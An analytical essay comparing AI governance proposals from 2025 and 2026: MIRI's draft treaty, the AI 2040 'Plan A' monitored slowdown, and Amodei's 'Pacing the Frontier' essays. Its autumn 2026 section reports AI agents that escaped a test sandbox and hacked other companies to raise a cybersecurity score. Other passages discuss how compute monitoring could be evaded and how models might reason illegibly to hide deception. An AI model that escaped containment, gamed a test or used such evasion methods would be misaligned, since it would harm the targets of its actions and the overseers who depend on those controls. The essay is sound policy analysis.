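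Each of the two countries would run its own verification through its intelligence services, to make up for the weakness of the joint institutions. The Technical Body would have to give both countries everything it receives, unfiltered. A French company applying to train a medium-sized model would therefore disclose information about its work to two foreign governments, and France would have no veto.

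The drafters see the consensus rule as protection against pressure to loosen the limits, but it also makes the limits harder to tighten. If training methods improve, the head of the Technical Body can lower a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both members approve it. A government that benefited from the looser limit could therefore block the change by withholding its consent. Because the agreement depends on the limits keeping pace with research, this may be a more serious flaw than the exclusion of smaller countries.

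### Force and withdrawal

Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. These can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. Except in an emergency, they come only after trade sanctions, visa bans, asset restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

The party using force must keep civilian harm as low as practical, explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat has ended. It may not annex territory or try to change the government. Other parties agree not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, although under the consensus rule the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

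The idea has much in common with MAIM, in which states hold back because rivals might sabotage their projects. MIRI criticised MAIM for having vague red lines. Article II of the draft sets a clearer one by presuming that any unauthorised run above 10^24 FLOP is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would also give states better evidence than spying alone. The line is less clear for research, where governments could disagree about whether a discovery was significant enough to count.

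The promise not to retaliate binds only parties, so a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. The drafters argue that states would be willing to use force against a danger of this kind whatever a treaty said, and that stating the rules openly makes the threat of force and its limits clearer. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

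A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. A government that wanted to race for superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The articles contain only minimal deterrents, so the drafters also mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

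### Introducing the agreement in stages

Appendix C describes six stages through which governments might reach such an agreement. The drafters call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries also start tracking their own chips and researching verification. In the second stage, they set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and tell each other before large training runs. They do not negotiate limits until the third stage, when they also test ways to check them, and the full agreement takes effect in the fourth.

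The last two stages cover how the halt would end. Researchers would first try to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, while governments dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power. The world would then build superintelligence under continued supervision. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had years of success and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. They leave the exact conditions open, so a future council would have to decide how much evidence is enough.

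### The September version and its international agency

The November text was a revision. In August 2025, Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* presented a draft with sixteen articles. The following month, MIRI published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The book gives eight chips as a clearly safe limit, and the treaty doubled that to sixteen. MIRI's introductory note, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says that members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals and warns that the drafters aren't policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes.

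The limits on training and clusters are almost the same in both versions, but the institutions are very different. The September treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), with a conference in which every party has one vote. The agency's 15-member executive council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by region.

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
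|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, mostly deciding by majority | United States and China at first, deciding by consensus |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Permitted techniques | No list | Only those on a list |
| Restricted AI research | Any gain in frontier methods' capability or efficiency, and any approach beyond machine learning | Major advances towards superintelligence, or methods that undermine verification |
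| Tracking of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |
| Chip production | No yearly cap | Optional yearly cap |

In the earlier version, a majority of the council could order an inspection in China or the United States over that country's objection, and information about lawful training runs stayed with the agency instead of going to the two governments. That version would have given smaller countries much more influence and made it harder for a superpower violating the agreement to use procedure to avoid scrutiny.

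The revision gives up these advantages to make the agreement more acceptable to the United States and China. In the November notes, Scher and colleagues say they want to give each country the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible. This may be realistic, since neither government is likely to let a majority of other states decide who enters its most sensitive sites. But it makes the agreement depend much more on what the two countries' spies can find.

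### Is the 16-chip limit too low?

One critic calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years, or about 1,000 with 8-bit arithmetic, to match the largest training runs of 2025, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Those runs hadn't caused a catastrophe, so the critic suggested allowing about 64 chips. Even if training became ten times as efficient, that many would need around 50 years to produce an equally capable model.

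The draft agreement protects a much lower limit. With 8-bit arithmetic, 64 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, compared with two years for 16. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years, so the critic's margin would last only if the research ban worked very well. MIRI agrees that the largest models at the time weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but it wants to keep training well below their scale because nobody knows how far away the danger is.

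If the research ban holds and the 2025 models are a safe standard, 64 chips is a reasonable limit and would spare many university laboratories. If either assumption is wrong, the lower limit provides useful extra time, but only to the extent that governments can find such small clusters.

### Are the research bans excessive?

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that it is necessary here because AI improves through both computation and better methods, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They hope the ban can be narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI.

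The draft doesn't settle the boundary between permitted applications and restricted improvements. An advance in training methods for protein models might work just as well for general-purpose ones. Officials would have to decide which category it belonged to, perhaps before anyone knew how widely it applied. They could also change the categories as the field developed, so a researcher's lawful project might become prohibited.

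Some people who accept that a halt might have to last for decades still oppose the ban, because it would slow safety research too. Researchers learn about alignment by experimenting on capable models, and stronger models could do some of the research. If alignment can be solved within a few years, a ban could delay the solution considerably.

The drafters reply that early systems may be unable to solve the hardest alignment problems, while systems strong enough to solve them may already be too dangerous to trust. The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI could be capable enough to make a real difference to safety research and still be kept under control. People who think so have good reason to want a more permissive agreement. The draft would let governments relax the rules if evidence emerged that such an AI was possible, but it would also make that evidence harder to gather.

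### Would the powers invite authoritarian abuse?

The agreement would concentrate computing in a few places, give officials access to training data and have governments track scientists. The drafters acknowledge that a government could misuse these powers. They argue that the current course is worse, because whoever builds a superintelligence that obeys its owner could gain unrivalled power, and only one to ten people might control it. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear research. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control.

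This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. It is much weaker for someone who thinks superintelligence is far off or impossible, since that person sees harm in the new powers and no comparable danger for them to prevent. The safeguards are also mostly suggestions. Apart from some protection for confidential information and whistleblowers, the draft leaves each state to restrain its own agency, and an authoritarian state is the least likely to do so. The draft improved slightly after September by dropping the tracking of researchers' whereabouts.

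### Is the missing political will fatal?

MIRI replies that many policies lack political support until a sudden change, such as a crisis, a near miss or a shift in public opinion, and that governments will then need a text ready to negotiate. Scher and colleagues also argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, because no other industry would be allowed to run even a 10 percent risk of human extinction. The stages in Appendix C are meant to let governments begin with less demanding steps before they reach that point.

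A slow start would make the final agreement weaker. The drafters think their plan would be technically sufficient if it began immediately, and they set its limits for a start within one or two years. The START I nuclear treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, it falls almost 20,000-fold over nine years. The ban on training would then have to begin at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP to block the same models, and a single H100 can perform that much computation in 14 hours. The first two stages would not slow that decline, because they restrict neither training nor research.

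## July 2026: the AI 2040 plan for a monitored slowdown

Scher and colleagues would halt almost all large training runs. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published eight months after their draft, on 9 July 2026, would let companies go on building more capable models, but slowly and where their rivals can see what they are doing. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it, and they call this course Plan A. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence describes it as an arms control deal. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly, so each could take its time over safety without worrying that the other was racing ahead.

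The plan is a year-by-year story. Larsen and his co-authors think most AI policies look workable only because nobody has tried to write a detailed, plausible account of them succeeding. They recommend the policies in the story and predict their consequences. In the story, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, when AI systems are close to taking over AI research. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months and resumes in January 2030 under joint supervision. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, according to the AI Futures Project, it would have arrived in 2030.

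Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog Astral Codex Ten why the plan doesn't call for a much longer halt. Arms control deals tend to break down. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in 2026. The planners therefore want to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two. They also fear that one company or government could use AI to seize power, so they want many companies in several countries to reach the same level.

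### Finding the chips

The two governments would first take joint control of new chips. Factories could sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check the shipments. The governments would then locate existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. Finally, they would move nearly all existing chips to monitored sites. 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives the share of AI computing power in large sites that governments could declare as about 99 percent.

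AI 2040 estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence, if China started diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out the plan competently. It gives this range an 80 percent chance of being right. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75 percent of the 200 million that exist in the story at the start of 2029.

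That is more than 90,000 times the 16-chip cluster limit in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues want any hidden cluster to be too small to reach a fixed training limit, while Plan A tolerates a large hidden project as long as it falls far behind the monitored ones.

Recent smuggling suggests that sales records alone would be a poor guide to where chips went. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power and more than the 500,000 or so that a hidden Chinese project has in one branch of the story. This doesn't refute the story's figure, because many smuggled chips may be in large data centres that China would have to declare, and 660,000 is only 0.3 percent of the total in 2029.

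### Two kinds of data centre

Plan A separates data centres that run finished models from those that develop new ones. The first kind, inference data centres, would serve chatbots, office software and robots, and could run only approved models. Users could send in any request, but only outputs that monitors had traced to an approved model could leave the data centre, which would stop anyone from copying out the weights.

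Research data centres would handle training and experiments. They are the more dangerous kind because they could start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Companies would still own their machines, but several companies would share a campus. American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would record what each company did there. Anyone could buy computing time and get the same access as a company's own researchers.

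The rules for using a model would depend on the task. AI systems that do AI research would have to stay inside the research sites under strict controls. Systems that help build robots or chips, or do research relevant to engineered pandemics, could run in inference data centres if the operator recorded everything they did. Most other uses would face lighter rules.

To protect the weights, the planners would limit data leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second. Alexander writes that stealing a model over such a connection would take decades. For a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, however, it would take

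10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 12 days

A theft would take 20 years only if the file were larger than 600 terabytes. For smaller models, the limit would have to be much tighter, or someone would have to notice the theft. Someone could notice it, since a public database would hold a copy of everything that left the site.

### Who raises the ceiling

The main limit in Plan A is a ceiling on what models can do, which the American and Chinese governments would agree on and raise together. Each country would regulate its own companies while the other checked the results, without a global regulator. Other countries would have little say over the rules, but in return for joining they would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

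The ceiling would rise through the early 2030s and stop around the level of the best human experts. Developers would then put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Because the systems might not be trustworthy, AI from rival companies would monitor them and people would keep testing the defences. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

The two governments would also try to make most progress come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a hidden project can copy a published algorithm but not a chip. This reverses the usual approach of restricting computation.

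Restricting algorithms requires much more judgement than counting operations. In one critic's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset meant to make its model more pleasant to use. Academics abroad suspect that the dataset also made the model smarter, though standard tests don't show it. The American regulator is already busy with complaints about other countries' models. Officials would have to decide whether a small improvement mattered and then persuade a rival government, whereas an inspector enforcing a FLOP limit could at least check a number.

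AI 2040 lists possible failures that have more to do with people than with monitoring equipment. In several, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies or officials approve a safety case because they want the project to succeed.

### Why the research would be public

Scher and colleagues would restrict research so that it couldn't undermine the limits on computation. Plan A would require developers to publish nearly all their research, including code, training methods and experimental results. Model weights, much of the training data and a few other details would stay secret. Plan A compares this rule with three alternatives and very roughly estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

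| Option | Who could see the research | New training runs | Algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public, almost immediately | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Staff and auditors on site; outsiders get edited reports | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Staff and auditors who may not leave or send information out | Yes | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, since large-scale research stops | No | Not applicable |

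AI 2040 proposes making the research public, even though this option leaks the most, because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than hidden projects. At present, a government that wants to know whether a new training method is safe has to ask the company that invented it. If the research were public, academics, competitors and courts could check the company's safety case. More people could also work on alignment using the newest models.

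Publication would also weaken the incentive to race. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which lets people look for signs of deception. A company might get better results by having its model reason in a form that people can't read, and each company worries that a competitor will do so first. Under Plan A, each company would see if a competitor tried this and would have to share the benefits of its own attempts. AI 2040 predicts that most companies wouldn't try.

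Public records would also make it harder to give a model a hidden loyalty to its maker or to a government, because outsiders could follow each step of its training.

AI 2040 acknowledges that companies might avoid safety tests whose results could embarrass them. It also predicts that leading AI companies and much of the American executive branch would oppose the rule.

A more serious objection is that somebody might publish a method that makes dangerous AI possible on modest hardware. Plan A would then have spread the discovery to people chip inspectors could not find. The plan is meant to prevent this by slowing algorithmic progress in general and making it less profitable to look for such methods. That seems adequate if major advances need large experiments, which only monitored sites could run. The case for restricting research would be much stronger if a few people with ordinary computers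 could make such an advance.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A holds algorithms back while the number of chips keeps growing, which would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. According to Kokotajlo, governments could then race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. The critic Tom Davidson calls this extra computing power "dry tinder". In a list of further work in *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) estimates that cutting research computing power tenfold would make an intelligence explosion six times slower. If the same ratio applies in reverse, ten times as much computing power would compress a year of progress into two months.

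To deter breakout from the deal, AI 2040 proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy or disable the data centres that the other built after the deal, for example with kill switches on the chips. The two countries could also build in places where an attack wouldn't hit the owner's homeland, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A government considering breakout would know that it would lose its new chips and have to race with roughly what it had in 2029.

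The idea resembles MAIM, but under MAIM a state has to find a way to attack and rely largely on its spies to know when to do so. Plan A would provide the means of destruction in advance, and inspectors would supply much better evidence than spies. A government would still have to decide which violation justified using those means.

Knowledge can't be destroyed in the same way. After five years of published research, both sides could do more with their old chips than in 2029, so a new race might still be faster than the one they avoided. They would also have five more years of alignment research, which might make a new race safer.

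Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that survive a first strike, whereas data centres that are easy to destroy give each government a reason to use them before it loses them. A false alarm could also trigger their destruction. Friedman adds that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own and may not want to host another country's hostages.

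A government would gain little by destroying a rival's chips first if the rival could still destroy that government's chips in return. The scheme is therefore most fragile if a government can secretly disable the switches on its own chips.

### How much time the plan needs

Plan A depends on the deal starting early enough. In the story, the deal begins about a year before AI can automate most programming, and one member of the team would worry much more about hidden projects if governments waited longer. Kokotajlo's median estimate in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, a deal in 2029 would be too late to follow the story's sequence. The planners chose the deal's date for the narrative and want governments to act sooner.

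They also assume that a hidden project would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Larsen's ratio gives a rough check. In the story, about 100 million H100-equivalents do AI research at the start of 2029. A hidden project with a hundredth of that would go through the tenfold reduction twice, so a year of progress would take

1 year × 6 × 6 = 36 years

Larsen puts the ratio between 3.5 and 8, and the same calculation with 3.5 gives about 12 years. That supports the assumption if superintelligence is a year away when the deal begins. If it is only three months away, the low estimate falls to three years. The hidden project could use any published algorithms, which would shorten all these times.

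The planners give a hidden project in this scenario less than a 10 percent chance of winning and conclude that it wouldn't be worth attempting. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China might join and cheat anyway, because slowing America would itself benefit China. That is plausible, although China would also slow most of its own research and risk losing its new data centres if inspectors found the project.

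### Is the monitoring ready?

Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. The equipment for existing data centres would cost less than $10 billion, according to 80,000 Hours, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new one. Friedman is less confident, pointing out that the planners' own assessment lists core work on inspections, hidden communication channels and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet in the story, governments go from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

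The monitoring hardware is at the pilot stage. Amodo, the engineering firm that published *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is building a test system around a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system records the data passing in and out, then reruns some of the work to check that the results match. The startup Lucid Computing is running another test on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring there and publishes the results even when they are bad.

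Checking AI work by repeating it raises the question of whose computers to trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that the inspected country and the inspectors each repeat the work on their own computers, then compare results under confidentiality rules. The system is still a design, and it would have to prevent the inspectors' computers from leaking trade secrets.

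A simpler measure, which the MIRI draft also suggests, is to give inference data centres connections too slow for training. One independent assessment of the plan tested this idea on paper, with a limit of 10 megabytes per second for each rack. A full update to a trillion-weight model would take about a day to send. But a developer could compress the updates 146-fold and send one after every 30 training steps, as the makers of a smaller model did. At four bytes per weight, each update would then take

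4 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 146 ÷ 10^7 bytes per second ≈ 2,700 seconds, or 46 minutes

The 30 steps themselves would take about five minutes, so training would be roughly ten times slower. The assessment's target was a thousandfold slowdown, because hidden chips might amount to only 0.1 percent of the world's total and illegal computing on the monitored chips should be no larger than that. But the smaller model used only 20 groups of chips, and nobody knows how well the method works with the thousands of groups that a frontier data centre would need.

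Inspectors could make this kind of cheating harder by regularly wiping each rack's memory. In an early test by Amodo, a wipe took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A member of the Plan A team replied that keeping storage drives outside the racks might cut the time to 43 minutes.

Cryptography might eventually replace some of this equipment. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it ran a permitted computation without revealing the model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) says that no technical means of verifying training yet exists, but argues that such proofs could become practical. In the independent assessment's small experiment, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the computation itself. A data centre that set aside 0.1 percent of its capacity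 for proofs could therefore prove about one in a billion of its outputs. That might be enough if inspectors chose the outputs at random, but experts consulted by the Plan A team said that proofs for long conversations would take thousands of times more computation with current methods.

So far, these results support research and pilot schemes much more than they support a date of 2029 for worldwide monitoring.

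### Friedman's objection: who gains power?

Friedman accepts that the United States and China both have reason to fear uncontrolled AI, but his main question is who should keep the technological lead or decide when models may advance. Neither shared fear nor perfect monitoring would settle that. Monitoring can show that a government has broken a promise, but it can't give that government a reason to keep the promise as the balance of power changes.

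Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but those terms could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as a way of holding China back. Friedman also thinks Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control. The plan would require China to open up its research and the United States to direct private companies quickly, and he doubts either country is good at what it would have to do.

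Friedman reports that individual members of the team behind Plan A give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that they see a 48 percent chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

Alexander argues that China would agree because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. This strengthens Friedman's point about Washington. American leaders would give up their lead only if they thought racing was likely to end in disaster for everyone, including the winner. The planners believe this, and much of the story depends on a president coming to agree with them.

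Since publication, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese developers too, because they build heavily on American advances. This approach would avoid some of the early bargaining, but the United States would give up part of its lead while finding out whether Chinese companies really depend on American research. Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as notifications, limited inspections of civilian sites and crisis hotlines, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility.

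### Does tracking chips mean mass surveillance?

After several critics compared the chip rules to a global panopticon, Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Makers of medicines such as Xanax already face similar rules in the United States. The drug rules annoy doctors and patients, he writes, but haven't put everyone else under surveillance. He adds that the Trump administration introduced customer checks and security requirements for some chip sales in January 2026, with little protest.

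Owners of phones and laptops wouldn't need a licence. AI 2040 estimates that someone would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which would be impossible to do secretly. If production of consumer devices looked likely to double, governments might limit and tax the chips in them, or require designs that can't train AI.

Alexander concedes that chips would cost more and that the industry would become one of the most heavily regulated in America. He also regards the ban on training new open-weight models, which would begin after 2030, as a real loss of freedom. The planners hope that published algorithms would make up for this loss by letting other companies build comparable models. They predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. Alexander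 is less optimistic, since a government could adopt the ban but skip the rules that spread power.

Alexander's argument is convincing about the chips, because the inspections would fall on a few large companies. It is less complete about conversations with AI, which a critic worried about surveillance should probably examine first. He says the plan calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, where the operator keeps no record of what users write, but the plan would allow this only for models behind the frontier. People using the newest models would have less privacy, and guards would carry some of their records to the research sites for safety researchers to study.

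### What the planners left unfinished

The day after publication, Larsen asked other researchers to work out rival plans in the same detail. His suggestions included an indefinite halt, treaties limiting the number of chips, a single international project, and a version of Plan A that slows AI mainly by restricting computing power. That version of Plan A would reduce what Davidson calls dry tinder and be easier to enforce, though a hidden project would have a larger share of the world's chips.

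Larsen says members of the team had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain very uncertain. They also don't know how soon governments could tell whether their defences against the theft of model weights were working. In the story, both countries become confident in their defences in time to resume training in January 2030. If they weren't confident by then, they could stay paused, but at some point they would have to agree that the defences were good enough. A hidden project could also copy an approved model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the approved model's answers. Larsen wants better ways to limit how much a hidden project would gain from this.

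Larsen is especially unsure about government within the United States, which he says is further outside the team's expertise. The team has proposed a structure for the American regulator, but he is asking for better designs that would keep the regulator well informed and prevent the companies from capturing it.

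## Autumn 2026: proposals that begin with the developers

Plan A starts with an agreement between two governments about chips, and its rules for companies follow from that. Most proposals from autumn 2026 start instead with what a few American companies do inside their laboratories, and contain much less about chips or foreign governments.

### From an open letter to a White House accord

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

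A week later, an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case it became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 a day later. Because the letter asks only for the ability to slow down, people could sign it without agreeing on when to do so. OpenAI's own statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also leaves the timing open.

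By September, Amodei had decided that it was time to act, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. He says it has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is the OpenAI incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

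The essay proposes three steps, each with a different legal form. In the first, companies voluntarily give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Amodei says this needs government support because some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The third is international coordination, including with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

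The Trump administration preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, the president and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

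### Five principles for a federal law

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined what an American law should contain. The outline is neither a bill nor a treaty, and the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Many existing rules take effect when a company releases a model, which would be too late for an accident like the one OpenAI had during a test. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would also have to test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, internal use or training. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

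Evaluators would work inside each company, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. In his September essay, Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators and agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on self-improvement. After a company finished a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", it would have to wait before using it to improve future ones, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei chose a wait because self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, and he sees no reason to stop that. He wants to prevent the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without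 human intervention or understanding.

Finally, capability thresholds would stop a company from training or deploying a more capable model until its safety and security had improved to match. This requires a measure of capability. According to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter summary of the plan, Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. MIRI's doubts about judging other abilities by text prediction apply here too.

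These principles go further than Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked frontier developers to publish test results and regular risk reports, and to hire at least one independent evaluator. The framework also accepted that federal law would override state law on the specific safety matters it covered. Amodei now wants a federal law that mainly sets a minimum, which states could exceed in most areas.

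He would leave existing liability law in place, so a company that obeyed the new rules could still have to pay for harm caused by carelessness. Victims would have to show fault, which makes this weaker than the strict liability Aguirre proposed. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests a private supplement, in which frontier companies would jointly own an insurer that enforced standards and reviewed incidents. Each company would lose money when another had an accident, so it would have a reason to watch the others. But the pooled money would be limited, so damage could still exceed what the companies could pay.

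None of the five principles is a rule about chips or data centres. Amodei addresses chips through foreign policy, by asking for tighter export controls on China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies Amodei's requests as three bills: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The outline restricts who can buy chips abroad but includes no register of chips at home. The nearest thing to a facility rule is Anthropic's own security measure of keeping its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters.

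### How much time a wait would buy

Anthropic adopted a delay without waiting for a law, but its delay is much shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. It used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could end them.

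The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it, and that all progress halts during each wait. Anthropic's promise would then gain

6 generations × 14 days = 84 days

On the same assumptions, the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would cause a delay of 12 to 18 months. But Häggström's assumption of no progress during a wait is deliberately generous, since researchers can go on working with the previous model.

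Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much the 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI progress. If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

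The delay to the first milestone is therefore about as long as a single wait. The waits don't add up across generations as they do in Häggström's sum, presumably because the company keeps working throughout with an AI that is 60 to 90 days out of date. That lag sets the company back more as progress speeds up, which would explain the longer delay to the second milestone.

Lifland assumes that the wait covers every improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could therefore avoid the wait by releasing its improvements in small steps. Ten steps of 5 percent each compound to 63 percent, but none looks significant alone. An agency could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that completed a wait.

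Lifland supports the risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators, and agrees that government should be able to block dangerous models, but he disagrees with Amodei about capability thresholds. Amodei would slow a company only when its safeguards fall behind, which rewards companies for improving them. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for this and that officials and companies would therefore argue over every case. He prefers a fixed cap on the computing power a company may use for AI research, which would apply however risky a particular model is judged to be.

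### Accounting for a company's computing power

A cap of that kind requires someone to know how the company uses its chips. Three weeks before Amodei's essay, Lifland (2026) proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Companies could begin voluntarily, and a law could later require the reports. Lifland would like the figures to be public, but the scheme depends mainly on the audit.

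Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and reports using 50 percent for customers, 40 percent for AI research and 10 percent for safety. Auditors would have to confirm that the work they can see matches those shares and that the company has no hidden computing power. Baker and colleagues gave inspectors the same two tasks for states.

A government could then limit AI research to, say, 10 percent of the company's computing power, a figure Lifland uses as an example. Research computing would fall to a quarter of its previous level. Larsen's estimate for Plan A was that a tenfold cut makes an intelligence explosion six times slower. If the relationship is regular, a fourfold cut makes it slower by a factor of

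6^(log₁₀ 4) ≈ 2.9

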